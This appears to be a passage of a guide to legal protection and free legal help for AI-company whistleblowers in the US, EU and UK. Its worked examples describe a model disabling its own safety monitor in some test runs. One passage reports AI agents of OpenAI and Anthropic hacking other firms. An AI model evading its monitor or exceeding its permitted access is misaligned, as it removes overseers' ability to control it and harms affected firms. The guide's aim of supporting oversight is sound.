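His legal position was weaker than that of the three researchers in 2026. SB 53 did not exist yet, and poor security at an AI company is not necessarily illegal. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably cover a memo like his, but not sharing a document with outside researchers, so OpenAI could still have given the sharing as its reason for dismissing him.

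### Support and later changes

A private law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, represents Kim, who has asked the court to make the defendants pay his legal fees. It is not public whether he pays the firm himself or it takes a share of any award. He has a new job, so he can better afford a long case than someone still out of work. No lawyer, legal defence fund or whistleblower organisation is publicly known to have supported Wang, Korbak, Balesni or Aschenbrenner over their dismissals, although any of the four may have had private advice.

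xAI has announced no change in response to Kim's complaint. Ba left in February 2026 for a post at the University of Toronto, and nothing public connects his departure to Kim. Kim alleges that most of the safety team also left after his dismissal.

The three OpenAI researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to withdraw from work with outside evaluators. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they urged the company in their letter to keep its promise to bring such evaluators in. OpenAI did so in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

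The agreements address the fear about METR, but the dismissals probably did not cause them. Altman had promised wider access for evaluators on September 12, and OpenAI said on October 9 that it was already finalising contracts. A written scope could reduce uncertainty for the next employee in Korbak's position if OpenAI shows it to the staff who deal with the assessors. It would not make an assessor a protected recipient under California law, but OpenAI could partly make up for that by promising in the contracts not to punish employees for answering an assessor's questions truthfully.

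## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all employ people in Dublin and London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. These employees' rights depend mainly on where they work and which law governs their contract, even if the company is American. In the EU the main law is the Whistleblowing Directive (2019/1937), which set minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. The UK had left the EU by then and still relies on an act from 1998.

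### The EU Whistleblowing Directive

The directive protects people of any citizenship who report breaches of EU law in specified areas. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns one of those areas. In a guide for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch explain that the directive covers anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and suppliers' employees. A contractor who attacks models to find their faults is therefore covered by the directive, though not by California's SB 53.

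The directive also protects individuals who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of her report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, and LawAI considers this gap a strong deterrent to reporting in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel run by an impartial person or department. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If an engineer reports a fault on March 1, she should hear by March 8 that the company has received her report, and by June 8 what it has done or plans to do. She can instead go to a public authority first, or use both channels at once. The authority also has three months to give feedback, or six in complex cases.

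If the company then dismisses her, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The law presumes the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove it had justified grounds. California has a similar presumption, but only for the first 90 days. The directive also prevents a company from using an NDA against someone who reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal a breach. Employees cannot sign these rights away in an arbitration agreement.

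Unlike most American laws, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. Usually, the whistleblower must already have reported to an authority, and nobody must have taken appropriate action in time. Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough, but Article 15 of the directive requires a report to an authority as well. A whistleblower can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

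National laws do not always meet these standards. Every member state had adopted a law by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found weaknesses in several of these laws, including in their protection against retaliation. An employee therefore needs a lawyer who knows her country's law.

### How Article 87 extends the directive to AI

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act, so the Act did not need a whistleblower system of its own. The provision, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 87*, is a single sentence and took effect on August 2, 2026.

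A later amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not move that date. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 87. The delay affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not apply yet. The delay matters little at frontier companies, whose most important duties concern general-purpose models and already apply. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

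It is less clear whether an employee can report dangers from a model used only internally, because most of these duties depend on the company putting the model on the EU market. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. It also reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, a related question that the Office may have to settle.

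Before August 2026, the directive protected employees of AI companies only when they reported breaches in areas it already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, data protection or network security. An employee could have reported that her company had trained a model on medical records without a legal basis, or that an AI-powered toy was unsafe, but she would have struggled to find a law listed in the directive against releasing a chatbot that helped people make weapons. These limits still matter to anyone whose employer punished them for a report made before the change.

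AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive covered the AI Act from the start because the Act is a product-safety law. The Commission was more cautious, warning that protection would not automatically apply until August 2, 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). A court could still accept AIWI's argument, but it would have to explain why legislators thought Article 87 was necessary.

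### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025, eight months before Article 87 took effect. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a company whose AI systems the Office supervises. Users can write a report in any official EU language and attach documents without giving their names. They can then read updates and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous.

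AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI notes that outsiders cannot verify how well the confidentiality rules work in practice. The contents of a report can identify its sender, as they can in a company's own channel.

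The Office also runs a complaints tool that an insider could easily open by mistake. It requires a name and contact details and, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. An engineer who wants to report a dangerous frontier model needs the whistleblower tool.

If a report is credible, the Office can demand documents from the company and, if these are not enough, test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to tell the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion,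 the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a breach of SB 53.

The Digital Omnibus gave the Office further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They cannot search an office in San Francisco, where most of the evidence about a frontier model is likely to be, so documents from an insider could be especially useful to them.

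The Office began using these powers in late August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. No public information connects these requests to a whistleblower. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received.

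Staffing may limit what the Office can do with them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit for the riskiest models as small and cited a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people.

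People outside the EU can use the tool too, but the directive will not protect them from retaliation unless EU law governs their contract. AIWI suggests that Americans might still want the Office's confidentiality and expertise, and might gain protection through a separate report to the SEC. Trade secrets are another risk, because the American immunity for disclosures to officials does not extend to the AI Office. A Californian who uploads internal test results to the tool could therefore face a lawsuit that she would not face for sending them to state officials.

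### What UK law protects

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include danger to any individual's health or safety, even if the company has broken no rule and only one person is at risk. They also include breaches of legal obligations, even under foreign law, so a London employee can report that her company has broken the EU's AI Act.

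The danger must have happened already, be happening now or be "likely", which is a difficult word for AI safety staff. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as "more probable than not". An employer could argue that a 1 percent chance of a mass poisoning does not meet that test. The employee could reply that exposing people to a 1 percent risk of death already endangers them, just as a driver can endanger pedestrians without hitting them. Her reading seems better, but she would be safer describing both who is at risk now and what might happen later. She also needs to give facts, because a general statement that the company neglects safety is probably too vague to count as information.

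The act sets the fewest conditions on reports to the employer or to a lawyer. It sets more on reports to a "prescribed person", a person or body that the government has listed for a particular subject. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public from work activities, the Information Commissioner for data protection, and members of Parliament for any subject on the list. An employee who reports to a prescribed person must reasonably believe that the subject falls within that person's responsibilities and that the allegations are substantially true.

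In 2025, the UK's list of prescribed persons did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Unless the government has since added it, an employee who takes her evidence to the Institute, whose officials are best able to understand it, must meet the same strict conditions for protection as if she had gone to a newspaper. The same conditions apply if she reports to the EU's AI Office.

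In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who goes to the press only if she believes her allegations are substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and behaves reasonably overall. She must usually also have told her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the problem is exceptionally serious, and a model that could help cause mass deaths probably qualifies. The act also voids any NDA term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

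Staff in London have several weaknesses to contend with:

- The act covers agency workers and many contractors, but generally not job applicants, relatives, or contractors who run their own business.
- Most companies have no legal duty to set up an internal channel, investigate a report or reply to it.
- A dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the main reason for it. A company that had two real reasons can win if the other one mattered more. An employee too new to have ordinary unfair-dismissal rights must prove the reason herself.

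The remedies are better. Compensation has no upper limit, so it can in principle include lost shares. An employee who applies within seven days of her dismissal, and convinces the tribunal that she will probably win, can also continue to be paid until the case ends. If she earns £200,000 a year and the case takes 18 months, she receives £300,000, and she normally keeps it even if she loses. The seven-day deadline is easy to miss, so she should speak to a lawyer on the day she is dismissed.

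### The same evidence in three cities

Suppose a Californian company sells a model in the EU and the UK. The company's tests show that a user who bypasses the safeguards can get working instructions for a poison attack that would probably kill or seriously injure about 20 people. Managers have decided to leave the model on sale. The company has followed its safety framework and said nothing false in public. Three of its engineers, one in San Francisco, one in Dublin and one in London, have the same test report.

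| | San Francisco | Dublin | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she report the danger? | Probably not with protection, because SB 53 requires more than 50 victims and she knows of no breach | Yes, as a danger to health or safety under Irish law, and perhaps as a breach of the AI Act | Yes, as a danger to health or safety |
| Where outside the company? | Her own lawyer, who can look for a breach | The AI Office, or Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner | The Health and Safety Executive, or a member of Parliament |
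| Can she go to a newspaper? | No | If an authority fails to act in time, or the danger is imminent or obvious | If she meets the strict conditions for wider disclosure |
| What happens in court if the company fires her for a protected report? | She shows that the report contributed, and the company needs clear and convincing evidence of another reason | The company must prove that it had justified grounds | The tribunal decides whether the report was the main reason |

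The Dublin engineer is in the best position. Unlike the directive, Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to health or safety that break no law, as the UK's act does. If she also reasonably believes that the company has failed to reduce a systemic risk, she can report a breach of the AI Act. The directive protects reports to EU bodies in the same way as reports to national authorities, so she can use the AI Office's tool and keep her protection. An Irish tribunal can award her up to five years' pay for an unfair dismissal. That is generous by European standards, but an uncapped award in London may be larger for an engineer with a large block of shares.

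If the company used the model only internally and broke a promise in its safety framework, such as to keep a working monitor, the engineer in San Francisco would be better off than her colleagues in Dublin and London. She could report the breach of SB 53 to the California Attorney General, while the AI Act might not apply and her colleagues would struggle to explain whose health was in danger. They could also report the SB 53 breach, because Irish and UK law both protect reports about violations of foreign law. They would be safest reporting it inside the company, since the California Attorney General is not on either country's list of official recipients.

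## How free legal help works

Whether the law protects a whistleblower can depend on small details, such as who receives her report and how she words it. Few engineers can judge this alone, and a specialist lawyer may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Several nonprofits therefore advise AI insiders for free. Three of them also give grants: Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which works on risks from AI and biotechnology; Psst.org, which supports insiders in tech and government; and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in many industries.

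### First contact

The San Francisco engineer whose tests showed a model switching off its monitor can contact a lawyer without giving her name. She should use her own device and home internet connection, because her employer may be able to read anything on its own equipment. AIWI's *LASST*, a guide to the LASST fund, suggests opening a new account with the encrypted email service ProtonMail and sending only a very general description. For example, she could write, "I test models at an AI company, I have a safety concern, I have reported nothing outside my team, and I am free on Thursday evening." This gives a lawyer enough to reply to without revealing anything confidential.

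Psst asks for details of the concern through an encrypted web form that only its legal team can read. AIWI's *Psst.org* advises against attaching documents to a first message, even through this form. Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days. People can remain anonymous, but they must leave a contact address.

Before hearing the details, the lawyer checks for conflicts of interest. Lawyers generally cannot act against a current client without that client's consent, so the engineer has to name her employer early. She can usually withhold her own name for longer, but not indefinitely, because she might be the manager another client is accusing. A large commercial law firm may have to turn her away because it already works for her company.

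### When a conversation is privileged

According to National Law Review, attorney-client privilege requires an attorney-client relationship, a conversation whose purpose is legal advice, and a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In California, privilege also covers people who consult a lawyer to decide whether to hire one, so it protects an employee's first conversation with a lawyer even if the lawyer declines the case.

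Support organisations also employ people who are not lawyers. According to The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers*, privilege covers conversations with clients seeking legal advice, and everything else is only confidential. The organisation does not represent anyone until it has confirmed in writing that it will and the client has signed an agreement. Staff who promise confidentiality agree not to share what they hear, but a court can still order them to reveal it. Before describing the problem, the engineer should therefore ask whether she is speaking to a lawyer and whether the conversation is privileged.

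Attorney-client privilege protects what a whistleblower and her lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. If the company sues, it can ask her under oath whether she copied a file, though not what she told her lawyer about it. Giving existing test results to a lawyer does not make them privileged. Privilege also doesn't apply if she asks for help committing a crime or fraud.

Many people now describe their problem to a chatbot before they contact a lawyer. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Halgand-Mishra (2026) warns that an employer could demand the chat logs in court, and that sharing them with a lawyer later might not make them privileged. Halgand-Mishra directs The Signals Network, which several recent clients contacted because ChatGPT recommended it. A 2026 ruling in *Heppner* supports the warning. According to Mondaq's analysis, using a commercial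 chatbot can undermine confidentiality, and notes a person makes without a lawyer's direction are much less likely to be protected. Employees of AI companies have another reason to be careful, because their employer may run the chatbot.

The agreement with the lawyer should specify what the lawyer will do. Some lawyers agree only to review contracts and draft a report, and would not represent the client in court. Before she sends the report, the whistleblower needs to know who would defend her.

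### Documents the client has taken

The lawyer reads the engineer's NDA, share terms and any exit papers, and tells her which clauses a court would refuse to enforce, but cannot release her from the valid ones. She can usually discuss her employer's confidential information with her own lawyer when she is considering a whistleblower case. But the law firm Outten & Golden warns that this does not extend to classified information or the company's own privileged communications, such as emails in which its lawyers advise managers.

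A client can lose her lawyer if the lawyer reads the company's privileged documents. In 2011 a California appeals court let stand an order that removed a former VeriSign employee's lawyers from his case because they had read privileged company documents he kept when he left. A careful lawyer therefore asks what kind of documents a client has before opening any of them.

If the engineer has already copied files, the lawyer can tell her to stop copying, help her store the files safely, and choose the few that an official needs to see. She should not delete anything without advice, because a court could treat that as destroying evidence. The lawyer cannot send her back for more files or make unlawful access lawful. Often she doesn't need more, because she can write down from memory what the test records show and where the company stores them, and an agency with the power to demand documents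 can get them directly.

All three organisations refuse to support illegal activity. LASST will not support anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking. Someone who bypassed access controls to prove that a model was dangerous might therefore be ineligible for a grant when she faces the most serious legal claims.

### Who receives the report, and how to word it

A lawyer's help is most valuable before the first report, because some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. Dodd-Frank, for example, protects only people who reported to the SEC before the company retaliated. Whether a whistleblower receives an award can also depend on whom she tells first. The SEC recently refused an award to someone who had tipped off the media first (Rastello, 2026, *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*). A client who wants to contact both the SEC and a journalist should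 therefore let her lawyer file with the SEC first.

Wording can determine whether a concern is an opinion or a protected disclosure. Suppose the engineer's draft reads, "Management doesn't care about safety, and this monitor is going to get someone hurt." Her lawyer might suggest this instead: "On March 3 the model disabled its monitor in 6 of 200 test runs. Our published framework promises a working monitor for internal use. The model is still in use today. I believe this breaches SB 53." The second version gives officials something to check and names a law that the company may have broken. The lawyer cannot add a violation that the engineer doesn't believe occurred, because her protection depends on having reasonable cause to believe it did.

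Lawyers disagree about how much the wording can achieve. In TechTarget's June 2024 article *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, the law professor Geoffrey Rapp argued that an employee would have little federal protection unless she could fit her concern into an existing category such as securities fraud. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, thought the public-policy exception, which about 45 states recognise, should cover a valid concern about a catastrophe even if nobody had broken the law. Relying on Rapp's view is safer because courts apply that exception unpredictably. SB 53 has since given covered employees in California another option.

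The lawyer can file the report and speak to officials for the client, without naming her at first. The SEC accepts anonymous tips from anyone, but an anonymous tipster who wants an award must have a lawyer. Psst's lawyers may also help a client approach Congress or a journalist. No lawyer can guarantee anonymity or make an agency investigate.

Psst promises that clients can walk away at any point, but an official who has received a report can continue without the client. Someone who has sued under the False Claims Act needs the consent of the court and the government to drop the case.

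### If the company retaliates

If the company demotes or fires the engineer, her lawyer usually first works out the deadlines, which can be as short as 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. The lawyer may then write to the company to set out the claim and tell it to preserve its records. Many disputes settle at this stage. If this one doesn't, the lawyer can file a complaint with the Department of Labor or sue. The lawyer may also have to defend her if the company sues over the documents she took.

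Courts can order a company to reinstate a whistleblower, but she should not count on it. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for people in the industry, says "You won't get your old job back" and warns that courts move slowly. Her lawyer can negotiate the money in a settlement and the terms of any confidentiality clause, but only she can decide whether to accept.

The organisation that first advises a whistleblower may not handle her lawsuit. For example, Psst found an outside employment lawyer for Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who sued Meta at no personal cost, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. LASST can pay outside lawyers to defend a client against retaliation and to bring her own claim.

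### Three organisations that offer lawyers and grants

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* and its guides to the three funds show large differences in what each pays for:

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | AI insiders, and supporters such as relatives and journalists | Current and former tech insiders | Whistleblowers in many sectors, including AI |
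| Where | US legal issues only | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Court costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs, security, therapy | No | Yes | Yes, but not long-term living costs |
| Does the applicant's wealth matter? | Not for whistleblowers | Case by case | Yes |
| Costs not yet incurred | Sometimes, but prefers to pay afterwards | Possible | Preferred |

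Suppose an engineer owes $60,000 in legal fees and needs $12,000 for rent and $3,000 for therapy. LASST could pay the legal fees, and Psst or The Signals Network could pay for the rent and therapy. AIWI recommends contacting one organisation first, so that fewer people know about the case, and letting it coordinate with the others. If the matter is urgent, she can contact several at once, as long as she tells each one that she has contacted the others.

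LASST suits an AI safety case best because its lawyers specialise in the subject and it doesn't ask whistleblowers to prove financial need. Proving need could be difficult for frontier AI employees, who may be rich in shares they cannot sell. LASST can also pay for technical consultants a lawyer needs and for responding to a subpoena (a legal order to give evidence), which a client can receive without having sued anyone. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded the organisation in 2024.

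Psst is probably a better first contact for someone who has only part of the evidence, partly because it can match her with colleagues who share her concern. Its worldwide coverage applies more to its grants than to its legal advice. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, lists Psst as covering only the US and the UK, and notes that Psst's lawyers can practise in California. An employee in Dublin would also need an Irish lawyer. Psst tries to refer people to another lawyer when it can't help directly.

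The Signals Network offers the widest range of practical help, including safe housing, media training and help finding a new job. It can decide on an application in one to two days, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. Applicants need a lawyer for the formal application but not for the first conversation. The Signals Network's *TSN Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024) asks how much money they need, whether they could pay it themselves and which other donors they have approached.

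That form also defines a whistleblower as someone who has made, or is making, a disclosure to the media, a government body or a regulator. A literal reading excludes an engineer who told only her manager and then lost her job. She could become eligible by preparing a report to the Attorney General, and she should ask about this before assuming the fund will refuse her.

### Other places to find a lawyer

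**Whistleblower Aid** represents clients for free, except that it takes a small share of any SEC award. About half of its cases involve tech, according to AIWI, and its clients have included Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. It will consider cases in any area of US law or policy and has particular experience with people in sensitive government and national-security jobs.

**The Government Accountability Project** has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years. It charges greatly reduced rates and takes some cases pro bono. It helps people prepare disclosures and represents people who are facing reprisals after reporting a problem.

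**The National Whistleblower Center** is mainly an advocacy group, so it helps AI insiders more by lobbying than by representing them in court. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists it and the Government Accountability Project among the supporters of the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Grassley tried and failed to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026.

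AIWI's Contact Hub helps people choose among these organisations. It also lists organisations in the UK and Germany, and WHISPeR, which defends national-security whistleblowers and may suit an employee whose company does classified work. AIWI can advise on the choice, but it warns that conversations with it are not privileged, so people should not tell it anything about their concern. Most of the organisations it lists lack AI expertise, but their lawyers can ask AIWI to bring in experts.

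### What a case costs and who pays

Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI. Whistleblowers may also lose income for years, and AIWI puts the average loss at 7 to 10 percent a year.

Many whistleblower lawyers work on contingency, which means they take a share of the money if the client wins and charge no fee if she loses. AIWI puts the lawyer's share at 15 to 30 percent of whatever the government recovers, but this seems to be a mistake. Under the False Claims Act, that is roughly the whistleblower's own share, and she pays her lawyer out of it. If the government recovers $10 million and she receives 20 percent, or $2 million, a lawyer with a 40 percent contingency fee would take $800,000, which is 8 percent of the government's recovery. The company may also have to pay the lawyer's fees.

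Most successful cases are smaller. AIWI cites an average award of about $140,000 under the False Claims Act, of which the same lawyer would receive $56,000. The SEC does not always pay, but its awards are larger on average. Its *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report* records awards to 48 people, averaging at least $1.25 million each.

A lawyer who is paid a share of any recovery would have little reason to spend weeks on an AI safety report, because these reports seldom lead to one. If a company has a dangerous model but has not defrauded investors or the government, there may be no money to share. SB 53 gives whistleblowers no share of the penalties that companies pay.

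Retaliation cases are different because the lawyer's fee can come out of the compensation for the employee's own losses. If an Anthropic engineer on the median pay of about $557,000 won one year's lost pay, a 40 percent fee would be more than $220,000. Courts can also order the company to pay legal fees. A well-paid engineer with strong evidence should therefore be able to find a lawyer who works on contingency. She should still ask who pays for filing fees, expert witnesses and travel, since not every agreement covers them.

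Charity is most useful where a case offers no prospect of damages. Examples include advising someone before they make a report, which might cost a few thousand dollars and keep them from being fired, and defending a former employee whom the company sues over trade secrets, who may win and still receive nothing. Contractors and junior staff also need more help, because their lower pay makes their cases less attractive to lawyers.

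### Donors and their interests

The Signals Network names its main donors, who include the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation, The New York Times and the Future of Life Institute.

The clearest figure for LASST's funding comes from a third-party database, Longterm Wiki. Its entry *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* records $150,000 in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $50,000 in matching funds, and lists Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long funded AI safety work and was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this connection has affected any case, but an Anthropic employee who applies to LASST could reasonably ask whether a donor has a financial interest in her employer.

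LASST also has aims of its own. It helped organise a campaign against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and says this helped persuade the company to drop its original plan. If LASST supports an OpenAI employee, the company's lawyers will probably mention the campaign. A report that relies on documents and dates will be harder to dismiss as part of that campaign.

A more practical conflict could arise over settlements. AIWI lists "impact litigation", meaning lawsuits that aim to change the law or a company's behaviour, among LASST's interests. A public judgment on who counts as a covered employee under SB 53 would help hundreds of people, but the client might prefer a confidential settlement and a new job. Under lawyers' professional rules, the client decides whether to settle, and donors may not interfere with the lawyer's judgement. But those rules don't stop a fund from choosing clients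 whose cases best serve its aims.

### How many people they can help

The Signals Network publishes the most detailed figures. Its *2024 in review* reports 151 requests and 40 people supported in 2024, and its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) reports 556 requests and 79 people supported in 2025. The number of people supported nearly doubled, but the ratio of people supported to requests fell from about one in four to one in seven. The share who were not supported is not exactly a rejection rate, because some of them may have needed only a referral or had no public-interest case.

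Demand for The Signals Network's help kept growing in 2026, with 220 requests in the first three months. The organisation admitted in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that it could not help everyone who asked. In mid-2025 it had considered cutting its protection programme, team and fund, before donors gave more.

For the year to June 2026, The Signals Network budgeted $105,000 for its whistleblower protection programme, or about $1,300 for each of the 79 people it supported in 2025. One retaliation case at the top of AIWI's range would cost nearly twice the programme's whole budget. The organisation spends far more on staff, and the $105,000 excludes its own lawyers' time, so the help is worth more than the average suggests. Still, it can pay for a consultation, a temporary move or some therapy much more easily than for a trial.

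Psst had five employees in 2025 and relied on a network of outside lawyers, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. It received roughly 100 requests in its first year, 55 of them through its encrypted form. Most of the people who contacted it wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. In late 2025 Psst was still raising money for a longer-term legal defence fund, so applicants should ask how much money is available before relying on it to pay for a lawsuit.

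LASST's fund may no longer be open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive. AIWI still lists the fund in a comparison last updated in November 2025. Directories can be wrong, and emailing LASST would settle the question.

None of the three appears to have published how many frontier AI employees it has advised, how much it has paid them in grants, or how their cases ended. The closest figures cover tech in general. According to AIWI's *The Signals Network*, about a third of The Signals Network's roughly 40 cases in one recent year were in tech, or about 13. In its first case, Psst helped a Microsoft employee expose the company's contracts to supply AI to oil companies, but the concern was climate rather than dangerous models. The only 2025 client The Signals Network has named is a former commander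 in a California sheriff's office.

Few clients are named because of confidentiality, and 78 of The Signals Network's 79 clients in 2025 stayed anonymous. But the three organisations could jointly publish the missing totals, the number of AI clients and the sum of grants, without identifying anyone. Donors would then know whether the money was reaching people at frontier companies.

All three have so few staff that they have to choose among cases, and they can refuse any case and set the size of any grant. The Signals Network warns that nobody can rely on its support in advance. An insider should therefore get a written commitment from a defence fund, with an amount and a list of the costs it covers, before she sends a report that could get her fired.

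British employees have an easier first step because they can call Protect, a UK charity that runs a free legal advice line. The line took 3,589 new cases in 2025, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Protect Publishes its Impact Report for 2025* (2026). That is more than six times the number of requests The Signals Network received that year. Protect can advise an employee on how to word a report before she sends it, but it is not a law firm and would not take a frontier lab to court.

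## Technical advice and matched reporting

An insider with a worrying test result may not know whether it is dangerous, or whether colleagues have seen the same thing. Asking colleagues could answer both questions, but it would reveal her concern. Asking an outside researcher could breach her confidentiality agreement, and such contacts can become contentious, as OpenAI's 2026 dismissals show. Two nonprofits offer alternatives. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts anonymous questions to independent experts, and Psst's Safe can hold a concern until someone else at the same company reports a similar one.

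### How Third Opinion works

AIWI began in early 2024 as OAISIS, led by two former tech entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl. The German nonprofit Whistleblower Netzwerk hosts it. OAISIS announced its Third Opinion service that December in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). The founders had concluded from a year of research that insiders lacked a neutral adviser they could trust.

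AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process:

1. The insider opens an online form through Tor, a network that hides her internet address. She submits a question that contains no confidential information and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI keeps no email address for her, so she has to check for replies every day or two.
2. AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous call, with her camera off, to make the question more precise.
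3. She and AIWI choose the experts together. AIWI recruits them for each question, and she can suggest people or refuse to let strangers see it.
4. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Their answers can take several weeks, and AIWI passes on any follow-up questions.
5. If she is still worried, AIWI refers her to an organisation whose lawyers can hear the confidential details. Where the law permits, AIWI also introduces the experts to those lawyers.

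AIWI's staff can read the question and the answers and hear her voice on the call, but they don't need her name or her employer's. A court could not obtain those names from AIWI if she never gave them, but it could demand any messages AIWI still had, as OAISIS acknowledged at the launch. AIWI deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity and keeps its server in Germany, so an American company would probably need a German court's help and might find nothing left. The experts may have their own copies, and their promise of confidentiality would not override a court order.

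Attorney-client privilege does not cover these exchanges, so her best protection is a question that contains no secrets.

The form runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software for anonymous reporting. GlobaLeaks has published an independent audit that assumed attackers would have AI tools and confirmed 29 vulnerabilities. AIWI says it uses the latest version, which matters because published flaws are easier to exploit on servers that lack the fixes.

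### Asking without revealing the test result

Suppose the San Francisco engineer wants to ask, "Our new coding model disabled its monitor in 6 of 200 test runs. We already use it internally. Is that dangerous?" The question reveals a confidential result that anyone on her team would recognise.

AIWI suggests asking what the threshold for concern is, so the insider can apply the answer to her own facts. The engineer could write, "If a coding agent sometimes disables the program that monitors it, what determines how serious this is? How often would it have to happen before a developer should stop using the model? Which innocent explanations should a tester rule out first?"

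An expert can answer this, but with less accuracy:

| What she knows | What she writes | What the expert cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| It happened in 6 of 200 runs | "Sometimes" | Whether the fault is common or extremely rare |
| What the logs recorded before each failure | "Disables the program" | Whether the model did it or the monitor crashed |
| Which other safeguards the company has | Nothing | Whether anything else would stop a harmful action |

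The missing rate matters a lot. If the company runs 10,000 coding sessions a day, a 3 percent rate means 300 unmonitored sessions daily, while a rate of one in a million means one every 100 days. But suppose the expert replies that any rate above 1 in 10,000 is serious if no other safeguard exists. The engineer can then see that her result is 300 times that threshold. Her sample is small, but the true rate is probably between 1 and 6 percent, which is still far above it.

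The logs are harder to replace. An expert who read them might notice within minutes that the monitor had run out of memory and the model had never touched it. Without the logs, the expert might suggest checking for this in response to the engineer's last question, but only if the possibility comes to mind. Follow-up questions can recover some of the lost detail, although each one makes the engineer easier to identify. AIWI tells people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could guess its source. It also recommends that they disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer.

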